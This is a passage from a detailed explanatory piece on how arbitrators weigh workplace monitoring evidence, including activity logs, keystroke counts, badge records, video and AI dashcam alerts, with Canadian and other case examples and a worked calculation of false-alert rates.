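Many programs mark a user as idle after a set number of minutes without keyboard or mouse input. The number chosen can change how much idle time they record. Suppose a worker reads a long report and scrolls once every nine minutes. With a ten-minute threshold, the software records no idle time. With a five-minute threshold, it records about 27 idle minutes an hour if it starts counting after the fifth minute, and all 60 if it counts back to the last scroll.

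Active-window logging records which program, document or website is at the front of the screen, and for how long. Time Doctor, for example, lets employers see the tasks, sites and applications an employee spends time on, along with login and logout times, according to the law firm Fasken. The records don't show whether anyone is looking at the window. Someone also has to decide which windows count as work, which is hard for a site like YouTube that hosts both training videos and football.

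A login record shows when an account opened a session, and a connection record shows when it connected to the VPN, the secure link between a home computer and the employer's network. A worker can log in without starting work, or do an hour's reading before logging in.

File-access logs are more specific, since they list which account opened, changed or deleted which file. But one click on a folder can generate hundreds of entries, so the number of entries is a poor guide to how many decisions the user made. Door-badge systems record a card at a reader, so they miss anyone who follows a colleague through an open door. Many buildings also require a badge to enter but not to leave.

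All these systems identify an account or a card, and someone else with the password or card leaves the same trace as its owner. Mondaq's *When Time Theft Meets Silence* describes an Ontario court decision that upheld a dismissal over employees swapping time cards.

### From no activity to dishonesty

An employer that alleges time theft based on an activity log has to show that the worker was not working when the log recorded no activity, and that the worker lied about it.

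The employer must first show that the log was complete, meaning that the software was running all day, the clock was right, the account belonged to the worker, and she did not use a second device. Its own administrator can usually testify to most of this.

Whether a gap in computer activity means an employee wasn't working depends on the job. A data-entry clerk who types nothing for three hours has probably done no work, but an auditor may have been reading. The best test is output. If an employee claims eight hours on a client's accounts but changed no files, sent no emails and left no notes, that is independent evidence that the gap in the log was time not worked. Colleagues' logs also help. If the team's best performers also have two inactive hours a day, those gaps are part of the job.

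Dishonesty requires a false claim, normally on a timesheet, and some reason to think the worker knew it was false. HR Law Canada's *Retirement home worker wins arbitration after being fired for alleged time theft* describes a dietary aide in Ontario who entered her regular hours for three days in January 2025 when she had not worked. Her employer fired her for time theft, but she won compensation because the arbitrator found no evidence of fraud or attempted fraud. Canadian HR Reporter's *Firing of worker for too many breaks challenged as excessive* describes a package sorter who overstayed his breaks. The arbitrator could not account for 57 minutes but called it misuse of time rather than time theft, partly because nobody alleged that the worker had falsified a record. A salaried employee who fills in no timesheet may have made no claim that could be false.

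Small doubts about each step in the employer's case can make the whole case doubtful. Suppose the arbitrator is 90 percent sure that the log is complete, 75 percent sure that a complete log would mean the worker did no work, and 70 percent sure that a worker who did nothing knew she was claiming pay dishonestly. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that all three hold is about 47 percent. Arbitrators don't multiply their findings like this, but they can ask the employer for evidence on each step, and in stronger cases the employer has it.

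### Keystroke counts as proof

No Canadian or US labor award decided mainly on keystroke counts appears to be public. Computer activity records more often support other evidence. In the Quebec time-theft case, reports on a receptionist's computer use supported video evidence. In a Washington State case heard in 2019, an inspector claimed to have studied on the internet before 10 a.m., but the IT department found that he had not logged in until 9:55. Ahearn, in *Opinion and Award*, upheld the dismissal mainly because investigators had followed the man on four days and seen him at home, or at work sites for far fewer hours than he reported.

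The closest decision on keystrokes is Australian. In July 2023 the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, rejected an unfair dismissal claim by a consultant who had worked for the insurer IAG for 18 years. IAG had reviewed logs from her company laptop showing the first and last event of each day, activity by the hour, and VPN connections. According to HRM Asia's *Employee in Australia fired over WFH inactivity* (2023), the review covered 49 working days and found that she had worked less than her rostered hours on 44 of them and not at all on four. It also found 117 hours without a keystroke in October 2022 and 143 in November.

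Her manager said the job should produce more than 500 keystrokes an hour, but accepted that she might type nothing while contributing to a meeting. iTnews asked whether the 500 came from her colleagues' averages, but its article, *IAG used keystroke logging to investigate productivity of remote worker*, gives no answer. The benchmark hardly mattered, because she recorded no keystrokes in the hours in question. The VPN data may have added little, since IAG's own review noted that many staff connected only when they had to.

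The New Paper's *Aussie woman sacked for not typing enough while working from home* reports that the consultant doubted the data and said she also used other devices. Her manager gave evidence that the job's files and planning tools required the company laptop. The Commission found no credible alternative explanation. IAG also cited missed deadlines, missed meetings and unfinished tasks. Without those, an arbitrator would have had good reason to ask for her colleagues' keystroke figures.

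### Fifty hours at Reach CPA

The best-known Canadian decision on activity-tracking software comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and involved a non-union worker. Karlee Besse worked from home as an accountant for Reach CPA. In February 2022 she began weekly meetings with her manager, which she says she requested because she felt unproductive. That month Reach installed TimeCamp, a time-tracking program, on her laptop. In March Reach noticed a timesheet entry for a file she had not worked on. It then compared her timesheets with TimeCamp's data for February 22 to March 25 and found 50.76 hours that she had claimed but the software had not recorded as work, or slightly more than two hours per weekday.

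Stewart (2023), in *Besse v. Reach CPA Inc*, put the burden of proving misconduct on the employer, as an arbitrator would. Reach allowed personal use of the laptop, and Besse said she could not get the tracking program TimeCamp to separate that use from her work. Reach's videos showed that TimeCamp logged every document and site automatically and that Reach sorted them afterwards, counting Disney Plus as personal time and a client's file as work. Besse did not dispute how Reach had sorted her activities, and Stewart accepted the total.

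Besse's other defense was more relevant, because it would have explained the lack of recorded activity even if the log was accurate. She said she had spent much of the time working on paper copies of client documents, and had not told Reach because she was afraid of its reaction. But TimeCamp had also recorded her printing, and Reach argued that she had printed far too little for the work she described. It added that anyone working on paper would eventually have to enter the results in the firm's software. Stewart agreed that even if Besse worked mostly on paper, there was no evidence that she had uploaded the work.

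Reach tested the defense sensibly, by working out what traces the claimed work would have left elsewhere and then looking for them. The method would be less fair to a reviewer who reads a file, finds nothing wrong and changes nothing.

Reach also had a recording of the March 29 meeting at which its principal presented her with the figures. "Clearly, I've plugged time to files that I didn't touch," she said, and she apologized. Reach dismissed her the same day. She later told the tribunal that she had said what she thought the principal wanted to hear. Stewart found that hard to accept, since the principal had offered her time to consider the figures and she had declined.

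The software could not show that the worker was dishonest, but her admission did. A worker knows whether she opened a client's file, so on that point her admission is better evidence than the log. It is weaker evidence for the total of 50.76 hours. She said at the same meeting, "You can't fight the time," but she had just seen the total for the first time and could not recalculate it.

Stewart ordered Besse to repay $1,506.34 for the hours, which covered wages at $27.50 an hour plus the firm's pension and employment insurance contributions. The rest of the $2,756.89 order was for an unpaid advance, interest and tribunal fees. In *Employer awarded damages for remote worker's time theft*, Kriel, Gaudin and colleagues call it unusual for an employee to have to pay damages for time theft, and note that the tribunal's decisions bind neither the higher courts nor the tribunal itself. The procedure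 also limits what other decision-makers should take from the case, because Besse represented herself and Stewart decided on written submissions, so nobody cross-examined Reach's principal on how he sorted her activities.

### What an account did, and why

It is easier to prove from a log that somebody did something than that they did nothing, but the totals can mislead. The US Federal Aviation Administration disciplined a civil engineer, Evelyn Lee, after a forensic report counted 33,968 online "transactions" from her work computer in four months, many of them on eBay, Amazon and Etsy. That is about 400 per working day, or nearly one a minute if each transaction was a page she opened. If the report counted every image and script that a page loads, and a shop page loads fifty of them, she opened about eight pages a day. FedSmith (2020) reports that some of the activity was after working hours.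 The nature of the activity was more damaging than the count. The federal appeals court recounts in *Lee v. FAA* (2020) that the investigator found she sold handmade crafts through her own Etsy account and had often visited the site during work hours.

In a dismissal case at TELUS, a Canadian telephone company, nobody doubted which account was used, and the dispute was about intent. On September 18, 2019, managers told a team that its work would move offshore. The next day, a long-serving member of the team removed managers' access to 1,097 files and folders on the team's shared Google Drive. TELUS discovered this only in November, when a manager could not get access. At a meeting in December, she was evasive and gave no credible explanation, and TELUS dismissed her.

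At the hearing she said she had been rearranging files, deleting surplus material, removing people who should not have access, and changing ownership so that the offshore staff could take over. The union's expert suggested that the whole process could have taken five clicks, which would fit a careless mistake.

According to Henry and Gilmore, lawyers who wrote about the award, TELUS answered with an expert from a Google service partner. Removing one manager took five clicks, including one to confirm, and she had gone through the sequence at least seven times. The drive's activity log held 69 entries for her account that day, nearly all of them removals of managers, mostly her direct supervisor and the manager in charge of the offshoring. The expert also looked for the clean-up she described and found no sign that she had given anyone access, deleted redundant documents or moved files for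 the handover. Her level of access already let her share a file without changing its ownership.

Arbitrator Jolliffe concluded that she had acted "with wrongful intent to disrupt corporate operations" and upheld the dismissal. The evidence of intent was all circumstantial: the timing, the choice of targets, the confirmation clicks, her known skill with the system and the missing clean-up. The log was important because each innocent explanation would have left its own entries, and TELUS paid someone to look for them. An Alberta arbitrator also accepted circumstantial evidence as proof of time theft in a 2024 case at the elevator company Fujitec, according to Mondaq's *Time Theft Is Theft*.

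### Badges, gates and time clocks

Arbitrators have weighed swipe-card records for longer than data from activity-tracking software. In a case heard in August 1994, the employer believed that an airline ramp worker with more than 25 years' service and a co-worker had taken turns clocking each other out. The time clock recorded a clock-out with the ramp worker's card at 6:03 p.m. on March 24, 1993. A supervisor waiting by one clock to speak to him never saw him, and a scheduler saw the co-worker bend down near the ramp worker's mailbox, where the supervisor and scheduler then found the card. The next day, a supervisor watched the ramp worker swipe a card in the lunchroom, and a few minutes later another saw him swipe out in the room next door. The system recorded a clock-out with the co-worker's card in the lunchroom and one with the ramp worker's own card next door.

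In *Abernethy #5*, the union tested the clocks and showed that a user could make them beep or stay silent at will. The arbitrator gave the test little weight because it took place more than three months later and did not show a malfunction on the days in question. The strongest evidence came from a separate system, the airport's security gates, which recorded the worker leaving in the early afternoon of the 24th and not coming back, although he claimed to have worked most of the afternoon. The award gives his exit time as 12.637 hours (12:38 p.m.) in one place and 13.071 hours (1:04 p.m.) in another. The first figure is also the one given for the co-worker's exit the following day. Both times are about five hours before his card clocked out, so the discrepancy probably made no difference.

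Philadelphia used records from two systems against Michael Martinez, a city contract auditor who entered his own start and finish times in a computer program. His supervisor kept finding his desk empty in the morning and obtained the building's turnstile reports. On 23 days, Martinez's first swipe came between seven minutes and two hours and 21 minutes after the start time he had entered. Martinez said he often came in without swiping because his hands were full, either walking in behind someone at the accessible gate or going around the security desk. The union's president had once seen him go around the desk.

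Martinez's account implied that his first recorded swipe each day marked his return from a smoke break. In a July 2020 award, arbitrator David Reilly noted that the turnstiles also required a swipe to leave, so a break should have produced an outbound swipe before the inbound one. None was recorded on any of the 23 days, and Martinez did not explain why he would have skipped it. Reilly upheld the dismissal.

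The city had also listed 11 days on which Martinez last swiped out one to twelve minutes before his recorded finish. The shortest gaps could simply reflect a difference between the two systems' clocks. Reilly based his finding on the morning records.

A missing swipe is harder to interpret than a late one, since people can get through gates without swiping. At L3Harris, which maintains military aircraft at an air base in Trenton, Ontario, a mechanic named Hoover and three colleagues signed for a full shift on Christmas Day 2023. No guard was on duty, so at least one person in each vehicle had to swipe to get through the gate. If only Hoover's swipe had been missing, he might have been a passenger in someone else's vehicle, but nobody on the day shift had swiped in, which ruled out that explanation.

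The union cited a long-standing practice of paying a full shift at Christmas once the work was done, which could excuse going home early but not staying away altogether. It also objected that the swipe records were hearsay. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Long-serving employee fired after time theft allegation for Christmas Day*, arbitrator Jesse Nyman agreed in May 2026 that the records had weaknesses, but admitted them because the union had accepted them earlier and objected only in its final argument. He upheld the dismissal and treated Hoover's refusal to correct his timesheet as evidence of intent to steal time.

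In another PG&E case, the utility dismissed a line crew foreman in 2019 after a retired manager, asked to review records from the company's Napa yard, listed 22 dates on which the foreman had allegedly padded or otherwise misused his time. A 2015 agreement with the union limited discipline based on PG&E's GPS system. Hirsch (2023), in *Decision and Award*, applied rulings that barred PG&E from using either GPS or swipe-card data against the foreman. Hirsch also refused to remove the location data from a charge and judge it on the remaining evidence, because he could not tell whether the location data had led investigators to that evidence.

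PG&E pursued 13 charges and proved three. Two were based on the foreman's own paperwork, a timecard with no meal on it and an expense receipt for a meal on the same shift. The third concerned hours billed for a job on a day when his crew apparently did no work. Hirsch reinstated the foreman without back pay, almost four and a half years after the dismissal, and wrote that the foreman would have been in much worse trouble without the 2015 agreement.

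### Ontario's monitoring policy rule

Since 2022 Ontario has required employers with 25 or more employees to have a written policy on electronic monitoring. The policy must describe how and when the employer monitors staff and the purposes for which it may use the information. The rule doesn't forbid any kind of monitoring.

*Employee Productivity Issues* (Canada Employment & Human Rights Law, 2023), a law firm's commentary on the Besse case, warns that an employer will likely be unable to rely on time-tracking data for discipline if the software is inconsistent with its policy. It cites no decision for this, and the statute suggests otherwise, providing that the policy requirement does not limit an employer's use of information from electronic monitoring.

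A union would have a better argument from arbitration decisions than from the statute. In the 2015 Canadian Pacific cases, the railway's promise about its yard cameras was enough to have the video excluded. If an Ontario employer's policy lists security as the only purpose of its login records, a union could argue that this is the same kind of promise. The employer would reply that the law required it to write the policy but did not restrict its use of the data. No public award seems to have decided the point, so an employer that expects to use activity logs in discipline would be prudent to say so in the policy.

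British Columbia's privacy statute, which kept the swipe-card data out at Zellstoff Celgar, has a stronger notice requirement. Stewart's decision in the Besse case does not discuss that requirement. A union lawyer would probably have started with it and asked what Reach told its employee about TimeCamp when it installed the program.

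## Workplace cameras and AI video alerts

A computer log may show that someone used a machine without showing who it was, and a camera can often identify the person. In the Quebec time-theft case, the grievor was an evening-shift janitor at a residence, where the employer had a camera on the lobby and reception area to protect the building and its residents. The receptionist's computer sat behind the counter with its screen outside the camera's view, so the video showed a man spending long periods at the desk but not what he was doing. The computer reports showed personal web browsing but did not identify the user.

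Fasken reports that the two records, compared for the same days, showed the janitor browsing for many hours when he should have been working. He had told his employer that he was performing "security-related duties" at the desk. The video alone could not disprove this, because someone watching a lobby would also sit at the desk.

The way the camera worked was another reason to want a second record. It started recording when it detected movement and stopped after three minutes without any, so a gap in the footage could mean that the lobby was empty or that a man reading a screen had hardly moved. Adding up the clips might understate his time at the desk, and treating the first and last clips of an evening as one long stay might overstate it. If the computer recorded browsing during a gap, he was probably the one browsing.

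### Proving that a recording is genuine

The union in the janitor's case also objected to the form of the video. The employer's copy at the hearing was a cell phone recording of the footage playing on a computer screen.

Digital files carry metadata, such as the time of creation and the device that made them. When someone films a screen with a phone, the new file's metadata describes the phone video, not the original recording. Nobody can tell from it whether the playback skipped a section, ran at the wrong speed or displayed a clock that was an hour off.

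The arbitrator accepted that metadata is the normal way to show that nobody has altered a digital document, but still admitted the phone videos because the person who made them testified about how they were made, and they were clear and showed no sign of alteration. Fasken warns employers not to count on this outcome, since Quebec arbitrators have tended to uphold union objections when an employer has no convincing evidence of a video's integrity.

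A witness like this can confirm that the phone video matches what was on the screen, but not that the camera's clock was right. That probably mattered little here, because the janitor tried to justify his time at the desk rather than deny it. If he had said the footage came from a different evening, the employer would have needed the original file.

Transit managers in Cornwall, Ontario, handled their recordings better in a case discussed below. On the evening of an incident, a shift supervisor removed the hard drives from the two buses involved and gave them to a colleague, so the city could say who had held the originals from the start. An employer can also compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash, so computing it on the first day is much more useful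 than computing it a month later. The recording system's clock needs a separate check against an event with a known time, such as a sale with a timed receipt.

### What the cameras on two buses missed

A genuine, complete recording can still leave out what matters. Arbitrator Bendel (2024) considered a fight of less than a minute between a Cornwall bus operator and a pedestrian in October 2022. The operator was ahead of schedule and had stopped for a cigarette. He said the pedestrian asked for a light, twisted his wrist and head-butted him, and that he pushed the man away to protect himself. The city dismissed the operator for intimidating and aggressive behavior and for being untruthful about it.

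Two buses were parked at the scene, each with five cameras running. But the cameras were inside the buses, which blocked part of the view, and the sidewalk was so poorly lit that many of the images were blurry. The footage from the second bus had no sound of the altercation. The pedestrian, the other driver and the passengers did not testify. Reviewing the recordings took up a significant part of the nine-day hearing.

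A training supervisor, James Levert, testified that he was "shocked" to see the operator head-butt the pedestrian. He based this mainly on footage from the second bus's front camera. In cross-examination, he said the footage did not show who had started the head-butt or whether the pedestrian had grabbed the operator's wrist. He was surer about the audio, in which the operator did almost all of the yelling.

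Levert's two answers were based on the same images. Two foreheads meeting in a dark frame can look like an attack by either man, and a viewer who has already read the complaint is likely to see the attack it describes. An arbitrator can reduce this risk by asking a witness to describe what is visible in each frame before asking what happened.

### Three packets of salad dressing

Good footage can show what a worker did but leave their intent in dispute. On March 14, 2025, a part-time cashier at a Metro grocery store in Windsor, Ontario, shopped after her shift. At a self-checkout, she scanned one packet of Caesar salad dressing and put three in her bag. The two she didn't scan cost 79 cents each. Metro dismissed her for theft, and the union argued that she had made a mistake.

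In an award of May 14, 2026, Arbitrator Dailleboust followed earlier theft cases. Under those cases, if the arbitrator concludes after carefully considering the evidence that the worker acted with intent, the worker must offer a reasonable explanation. The cashier said she was tired, rushing to catch a bus and distracted by the busy checkout area.

Dailleboust watched the video many times. He saw that she twice seemed about to bag the packets without scanning them. The first time, she gathered all three with a bag of croutons, held them above the scanner and put them back. She looked over her right shoulder and, a little later, for longer over her left. The second time, she touched the packets, then let go when a cashier at the next checkout turned to speak to her. Finally she passed two packets to her left hand, scanned the one in her right, and put all three in the bag at once. He found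 these movements too odd for someone who scanned groceries for a living, and concluded that she had intended to take the packets.

He also compared the video with her explanation. She had told a manager that there was a lineup, but the other five self-checkouts were empty throughout. The only time anyone seemed likely to distract her, she scanned a loaf of garlic toast without trouble. After paying, she went back into the aisles for coffee, which did not fit with hurrying for a bus.

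Reasoning from something plainly visible, such as an empty checkout, is more reliable than reasoning from an interpreted gesture, such as the employee's hesitation over the croutons, which Dailleboust described as "spooked". The award mentions no footage of the employee shopping on other days, which might have shown whether she always handled items so awkwardly. She said she took the long look over her shoulder to call a colleague to enter her staff discount. Dailleboust doubted this because the employee had not finished scanning and had looked left, while the colleague was behind her to the right.

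The checkout machine gave little help to either side. The employee suggested that it would have alerted her if she had bagged three packets after scanning one. But the platform under the bag could detect only a change in weight, not the weight of each item, so it would have missed the extra packets whether she bagged them by mistake or on purpose.

The investigation began with a tip from a co-worker, who said she had seen the cashier with a salad that later disappeared. The video showed that the cashier never picked up a salad. The store manager noticed nothing in the footage, but the company's loss prevention investigators then found the dressing. As at Autoliv, where Crljenica admitted footage of long breaks, the investigation turned up conduct other than what had prompted it. Investigators who search a recording for any wrongdoing will find more ambiguous moments than if they checked only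 the original complaint, and each moment needs the same proof of intent.

Dailleboust upheld the dismissal, partly because the cashier had not apologized until she saw the video. Investigators had interviewed her five days after the event without showing it to her, and she had told them, "I have not violated anything." Such a denial is weak evidence of guilt, because a person who had honestly forgotten to scan two packets would also deny it. A denial is stronger evidence when the act is hard to commit absent-mindedly. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Worker's 10-year career ends after he refuses to admit to stealing*, a camera at an Ontario retirement home recorded a cook putting seven scoops of mashed potatoes on a plate and concealing an item under his apron. He denied any wrongdoing throughout and lost his case in February 2026.

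### From detection to a manager's screen

At the Metro store, somebody had to search the footage, but an AI camera does this automatically and sends people only the moments its software has classified as violations. A Quebec award about Coach Canada, a bus company, describes this process in unusual detail.

The company installed cameras from the telematics vendor Samsara across its fleet in 2023. Each bus had one camera facing the road and another filming the driver from head to knees. They recorded from the time the engine started until 15 minutes after it stopped. Canadian HR Reporter's *Quebec court draws hard line between legal and illegal employee monitoring*, which despite its headline describes an arbitrator's award, sets out four steps:

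1. The software detects an apparent safety incident, such as tailgating, running a red light, using a phone or driving without a seatbelt.
2. The system cuts out a video clip of 2 to 10 seconds.
3. Samsara's staff check the clip.
4. If they confirm the incident, they forward it to the company's management.

A G-force sensor also detected sudden braking or acceleration, sharp turns and collisions, according to HR Insider's *Consider the Legal Ramifications Before Deploying AI for HR Functions*.

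A driver who faces discipline over such a report may need to question any of the four steps. The detection may be wrong, as when the software mistakes a hand on a cheek for a phone call. A sensor reading may be right but misleading, since a driver who brakes hard to avoid a child produces the same force as one who was not paying attention. A clip of a few seconds may begin after the event that explains it. The vendor's reviewer sees only the clip, knows nothing about the route or the driver, and will probably not testify. The manager then receives a report in which both the software and the reviewer have already labeled the driver's conduct a violation.

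The union's grievance challenged the system rather than a dismissal, arguing that several features violated the drivers' rights to dignity, privacy and fair and reasonable working conditions under Quebec's Charter. On August 28, 2025, arbitrator Francine Lamy upheld the system's core function of detecting safety incidents because the company operates heavy vehicles, must transport passengers safely and answers to transport regulators.

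She found four other features excessive:

- Managers could watch the driver live, for up to ten minutes per bus per month.
- Designated staff could look at any stored in-cab footage, whether or not the system had reported an incident. The vendor kept footage for 90 days.
- The page showing each bus's location displayed a photo of its driver, which the system refreshed every two minutes.
- The company circulated incident videos internally for training. Blurring the faces did not help, because colleagues could still recognize the drivers.

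Lamy held that the company had not shown a rational link between these practices and preventing accidents. It could not explain, for example, why it needed live viewing when the software already flagged dangerous driving. Even at ten minutes a month, a driver cannot know when they are being watched. She noted that courts had compared continuous surveillance to "a foreman who constantly watches them throughout their shift".

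She gave the company 90 days to shut off these features. She also ordered it to limit which employees could see incident clips, and to stop using the clips in training unless the driver explicitly consented or the company hid the driver's identity completely. Each affected driver received $100 for the violation of their rights, according to Fasken's *AI-enabled Monitoring Systems in Vehicles* (2025). The award covered only the period after the company changed hands in December 2024, because insolvency proceedings had released the company from earlier claims.

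The award therefore doesn't settle how much an alert proves against a driver, but it does affect what evidence will be available in a later case. If a Quebec employer under such an order disciplined a driver over something a manager saw on a live feed, the union could ask the arbitrator to exclude that evidence under Article 2858. But the ban on browsing old footage may work against drivers. A driver who says he picked up a phone because it was sliding under the brake pedal needs footage from the minute before the clip. The union would do well to negotiate a way for an accused driver to have that footage preserved.

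### Concrete trucks and the ride to work

Arbitrators elsewhere in Canada have disagreed about cameras that film the cab, largely because the cameras differ in what they record and who sees the footage.

The union at Innocon, an Ontario concrete delivery company, challenged discipline against a driver recorded by a DriveCam camera. It made a preliminary argument that the cameras unreasonably intruded on privacy. The company said that collisions were damaging its safety rating with the provincial Ministry of Transportation. Arbitrator Laura Trachuk accepted that the drivers had a privacy interest, but found the intrusion limited. According to HRD's *Not everyone wants the latest tech?*, she reasoned that "only a small amount of footage is even viewed" and that the employer received an even smaller share. She also thought the damage to the safety rating was serious enough to threaten the company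 and its jobs, and she dismissed the union's argument.

The filtering that leaves a driver without context was therefore a reason to accept the system at Innocon. Coach Canada had the same kind of filter but let managers bypass it.

In July 2024, British Columbia arbitrator Jacquie de Aguayo ruled against in-cab cameras in a case involving Rehn Enterprises, a contractor whose workers cut trees by hand. The workers spent two to three paid hours a day riding to and from the forest in company pickups. In February 2023 the company began installing cameras that continuously recorded both the road and everyone in the cab, with sound. It did not present a policy until September.

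Castanet's *Forestry company breached worker privacy with dashcams* reports that the union objected to filming the cab and to using the road-facing camera while trucks were idling, but not to the GPS data or to road-facing video while trucks were moving.

De Aguayo agreed that the truck was a workplace, but found that the ride was more like time in a lunchroom, when people have personal conversations. According to Butler (2025), in *Rehn Enterprises Ltd. v. United Steelworkers, Local 1-1937*, she identified two main purposes for the cab camera. The first was to improve workers' behavior by letting them know they were being watched, which she thought had only a "speculative and tenuous link" to safety. The second was to investigate risky behavior that the software flagged, such as phone use or a missing seatbelt, which she accepted did relate to safety. But the company had no evidence that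 it had tried less intrusive measures, and the workers' interest in privacy during the ride was high. CLAC's *In-Vehicle Surveillance Cameras* (2025) adds that the company could point to only six safety reports in five years, most of them about damage to vehicles.

These trucks used the same Samsara software, and de Aguayo did comment on its reliability. It often produced alerts, sometimes in error, according to HR Insider's *Watching Out For Privacy*. An alert might also show a worker vaping, and the vaping could then be investigated. So a false alert about one rule can still get a worker into trouble under another. The company set the criteria for alerts and had not defined policy terms such as "infraction" and "incident", so workers could not tell what it might do with a clip.

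She ordered the company to turn off the cab cameras, delete the stored footage and pay each worker $4,000. The Coach Canada drivers received $100 each. The awards differ in too many ways to compare the amounts closely, but the company in British Columbia had recorded private conversations and had also failed to give the notice that the province's privacy statute requires. In January 2025, the provincial Labour Relations Board refused to overturn her award. That April, Butler held for the Court of Appeal that it had no jurisdiction to review the award, so he did not endorse her reasoning about cameras.

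In Ontario, the electricity company Hydro One wanted to extend a pilot program of vehicle cameras to its whole fleet. Its union objected, particularly to the cameras facing the driver. Stout (2026) set the question for arbitration on May 8, 2026, if mediation failed. No result appears to be public.

### When a clip costs a driver his job

A truck driver for the food distributor SYSCO in British Columbia lost his job in June 2025 after cameras in his truck recorded him driving through a stop sign in an industrial park. The company had already warned him in writing in August 2023, after he failed to stop for a traffic light. In June 2024 it suspended him for two days over a similar offense and speeding, and told him that this was his final warning. When managers first asked him about the stop sign, he did not remember the incident but said, "I stop every time." After watching the video, he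 said he could not deny it.

HRD's *Safety trumps progressive discipline as arbitrator upholds firing for safety violation* reports that the arbitrator upheld the dismissal. The collective agreement required the company to remove warnings from a driver's file after a year and suspensions after 18 months. The company had failed to remove the 2023 warning but did not rely on it, and the 2024 suspension was recent enough to count.

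Video was better suited to this charge than to the one at Metro. A driver who fails to stop breaks the rule whatever his intention, and a road-facing camera can show both the sign and the truck's movement. HRD does not say whether software or a person found the clip, but that made little difference after the driver's admission. The software's classification would matter much more for a charge like phone use, where it must identify a dark object in a driver's hand.

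Alerts can also count against a driver without anyone having to prove them. Waste Management had AI-triggered cameras in its Ontario garbage trucks, which saved 12-second clips covering the eight seconds before an event and the four seconds after it. A third-party company reviewed the clips and sent on those that showed a violation. Supervisors then watched them with the driver in sessions that Waste Management treated as coaching rather than discipline.

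In early 2024 a driver with more than 26 years' service repeatedly refused to watch footage of himself, which he called "voyeurism", though he was willing to watch the view of the road. He also shouted at managers. The company gave him disciplinary points for the refusals and outbursts, then dismissed him. Rosenberg (2025), one of the company's lawyers, says in a note titled *Canada* that the driver turned down an offer to keep his job under a last chance agreement. Arbitrator Wilson upheld the dismissal for insubordination. The union had not challenged the cameras or the safety rules.

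Wilson returned to the alerts when considering whether to reinstate the driver. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario worker fired for refusal to participate in safety coaching process*, the driver had triggered the system six times in 30 days, and Wilson took this as a sign that his behavior was unlikely to change. The driver had never had to answer those six events as charges, since coaching is not discipline. The article doesn't make clear whether the outside reviewers had confirmed all six. The driver's repeated refusals probably would have been enough to uphold the dismissal without them, but a union should object when an employer cites a count of unproven alerts at the penalty stage.

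The same union local, Unifor Local 4268, negotiated limits on alerts for Toronto school bus drivers in May 2026, when their employer, Stock Transportation, was switching from DriveCam to Samsara. Unifor (2026) announced that under the new agreement, the company cannot base discipline solely on automated alerts, risk scores or AI-generated ratings, and must investigate and review the footage before it acts. The agreement also restricts live viewing and access to footage.

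This is a weaker requirement than the one in the UPS contract, which normally calls for direct observation or other corroboration when tracking data shows a violation. At Stock Transportation, a manager may be able to satisfy the letter with footage from the same camera that produced the alert. A manager who watches the footage should notice if the system misclassified a coffee cup, but can't correct a wrong clock or see what happened before the clip.

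### How many alerts are true

The earlier example of 10,000 video clips showed that most alerts can be false when violations are rare, but it did not include a human check like the one Samsara's staff perform for Coach Canada. A second set of invented figures shows how much such a check could change the share of alerts that are false.

Suppose a company's 50 full-time drivers spend a total of 10,000 hours on the road over about five weeks and use their phones 20 times. The software detects 85 percent of these uses, or 17. It also raises one false alert for every 200 hours of driving, or 50 in total. Of the 67 alerts, 17 are correct, or about 25 percent.

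The vendor's reviewers now look at all 67 clips. They confirm 95 percent of the true ones, about 16, and mistakenly confirm 10 percent of the false ones, or five. The manager receives about 21 clips, of which about 76 percent are true, triple the share before review. A clip in the file is now more likely than not to show a violation, but about one in four would still wrongly implicate someone.

These results depend on how carefully the reviewer checks the alerts. If a hurried reviewer confirms half of the false alerts instead of a tenth, the manager receives 25 false clips along with the 16 true ones, and the share of true clips falls to about 39 percent. This is a reasonable concern, because studies suggest that human reviewers often accept a machine's label. The vendor's count of rejected alerts is a useful check. If reviewers reject almost none, either the software is unusually accurate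 or they are not checking carefully.

Better driving also makes each alert less likely to be correct. If coaching halves the real violations to 10 and the false alerts stay at 50, only 15 percent of the software's alerts are true, as are about 62 percent of those that pass the careful reviewer. An employer that tested its system in the first month, when drivers were still careless, could not assume the same accuracy a year later.

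The calculation treats false alerts as independent, but some drivers will trigger more of them than others. A driver who drinks from a dark travel mug might set off ten in a month. If the reviewer makes the same mistake as the camera, all ten go into his file, and he looks like the worst offender in the fleet. As with a badly drawn GPS zone, the repeated alerts don't corroborate one another, because the same error produces them all.

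When a clip is missing or too dark to make out, or the employer relies on a total number of alerts, the best evidence usually comes from a source other than the camera. If a driver's phone records show that he sent a text message at the moment of the alert, the alert was almost certainly correct. If they show no activity, he may still have been holding the phone, but the employer will find that harder to prove.

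### The dispute over a vendor's accuracy study

The two rates in the example would have to come from testing, and most claims about tests come from vendors. Two American makers of AI dashcams, Motive and Samsara, have fought over one such test for years.

Motive paid for a 2023 test-track comparison of cameras by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. Motive then advertised that its camera alerted drivers to unsafe behavior 86 percent of the time, against 21 percent for Samsara's. Samsara called the study misleading and said the testers had used its units with safety features disabled. It sued, and the false advertising claims went to a private commercial arbitrator.

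In February 2026 the arbitrator awarded Samsara $30.3 million, according to FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive's marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case* (2026). The award covered a dispute over access to Samsara's platform as well as the study. The arbitrator also barred Motive from repeating the false claims, and Motive has taken the study off its website. FleetOwner's *Both Motive and Samsara share wins and losses in ongoing legal battle* reports that a notice on Motive's product page now says the arbitrator found its claims that its camera was three to four times better than Samsara's "literally false". Motive's chief executive, Shoaib Makani, told staff that the company had commissioned the research so that customers could compare products, and that customers choose Motive after testing the cameras in their own vehicles. Motive won a separate patent case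 between the two companies that same month.

The ruling is sealed, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault lay in the testing, the advertising or both, and they have no corrected figures for either camera. Samsara has asked Motive to agree to publish the ruling. For now, an arbitrator in a discipline case should not treat it as proof that Samsara's alerts are accurate. Coach Canada, Rehn and Stock Transportation all chose Samsara, so the question may well come up.

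Even if the 86 percent figure were perfectly fair, it would be only a detection rate, and a driver accused on the basis of an alert also needs to know how often alerts are false. In the invented example, the software detected 85 percent of violations, yet three-quarters of its alerts were false. A camera that sounded an alarm every second would detect every violation but would also produce many false alerts. The study measured how often the cameras alerted under controlled conditions. Fleet Maintenance's *Latest in Motive vs. Samsara legal saga* recalls that people in the industry raised the problem of false alerts in real fleets.

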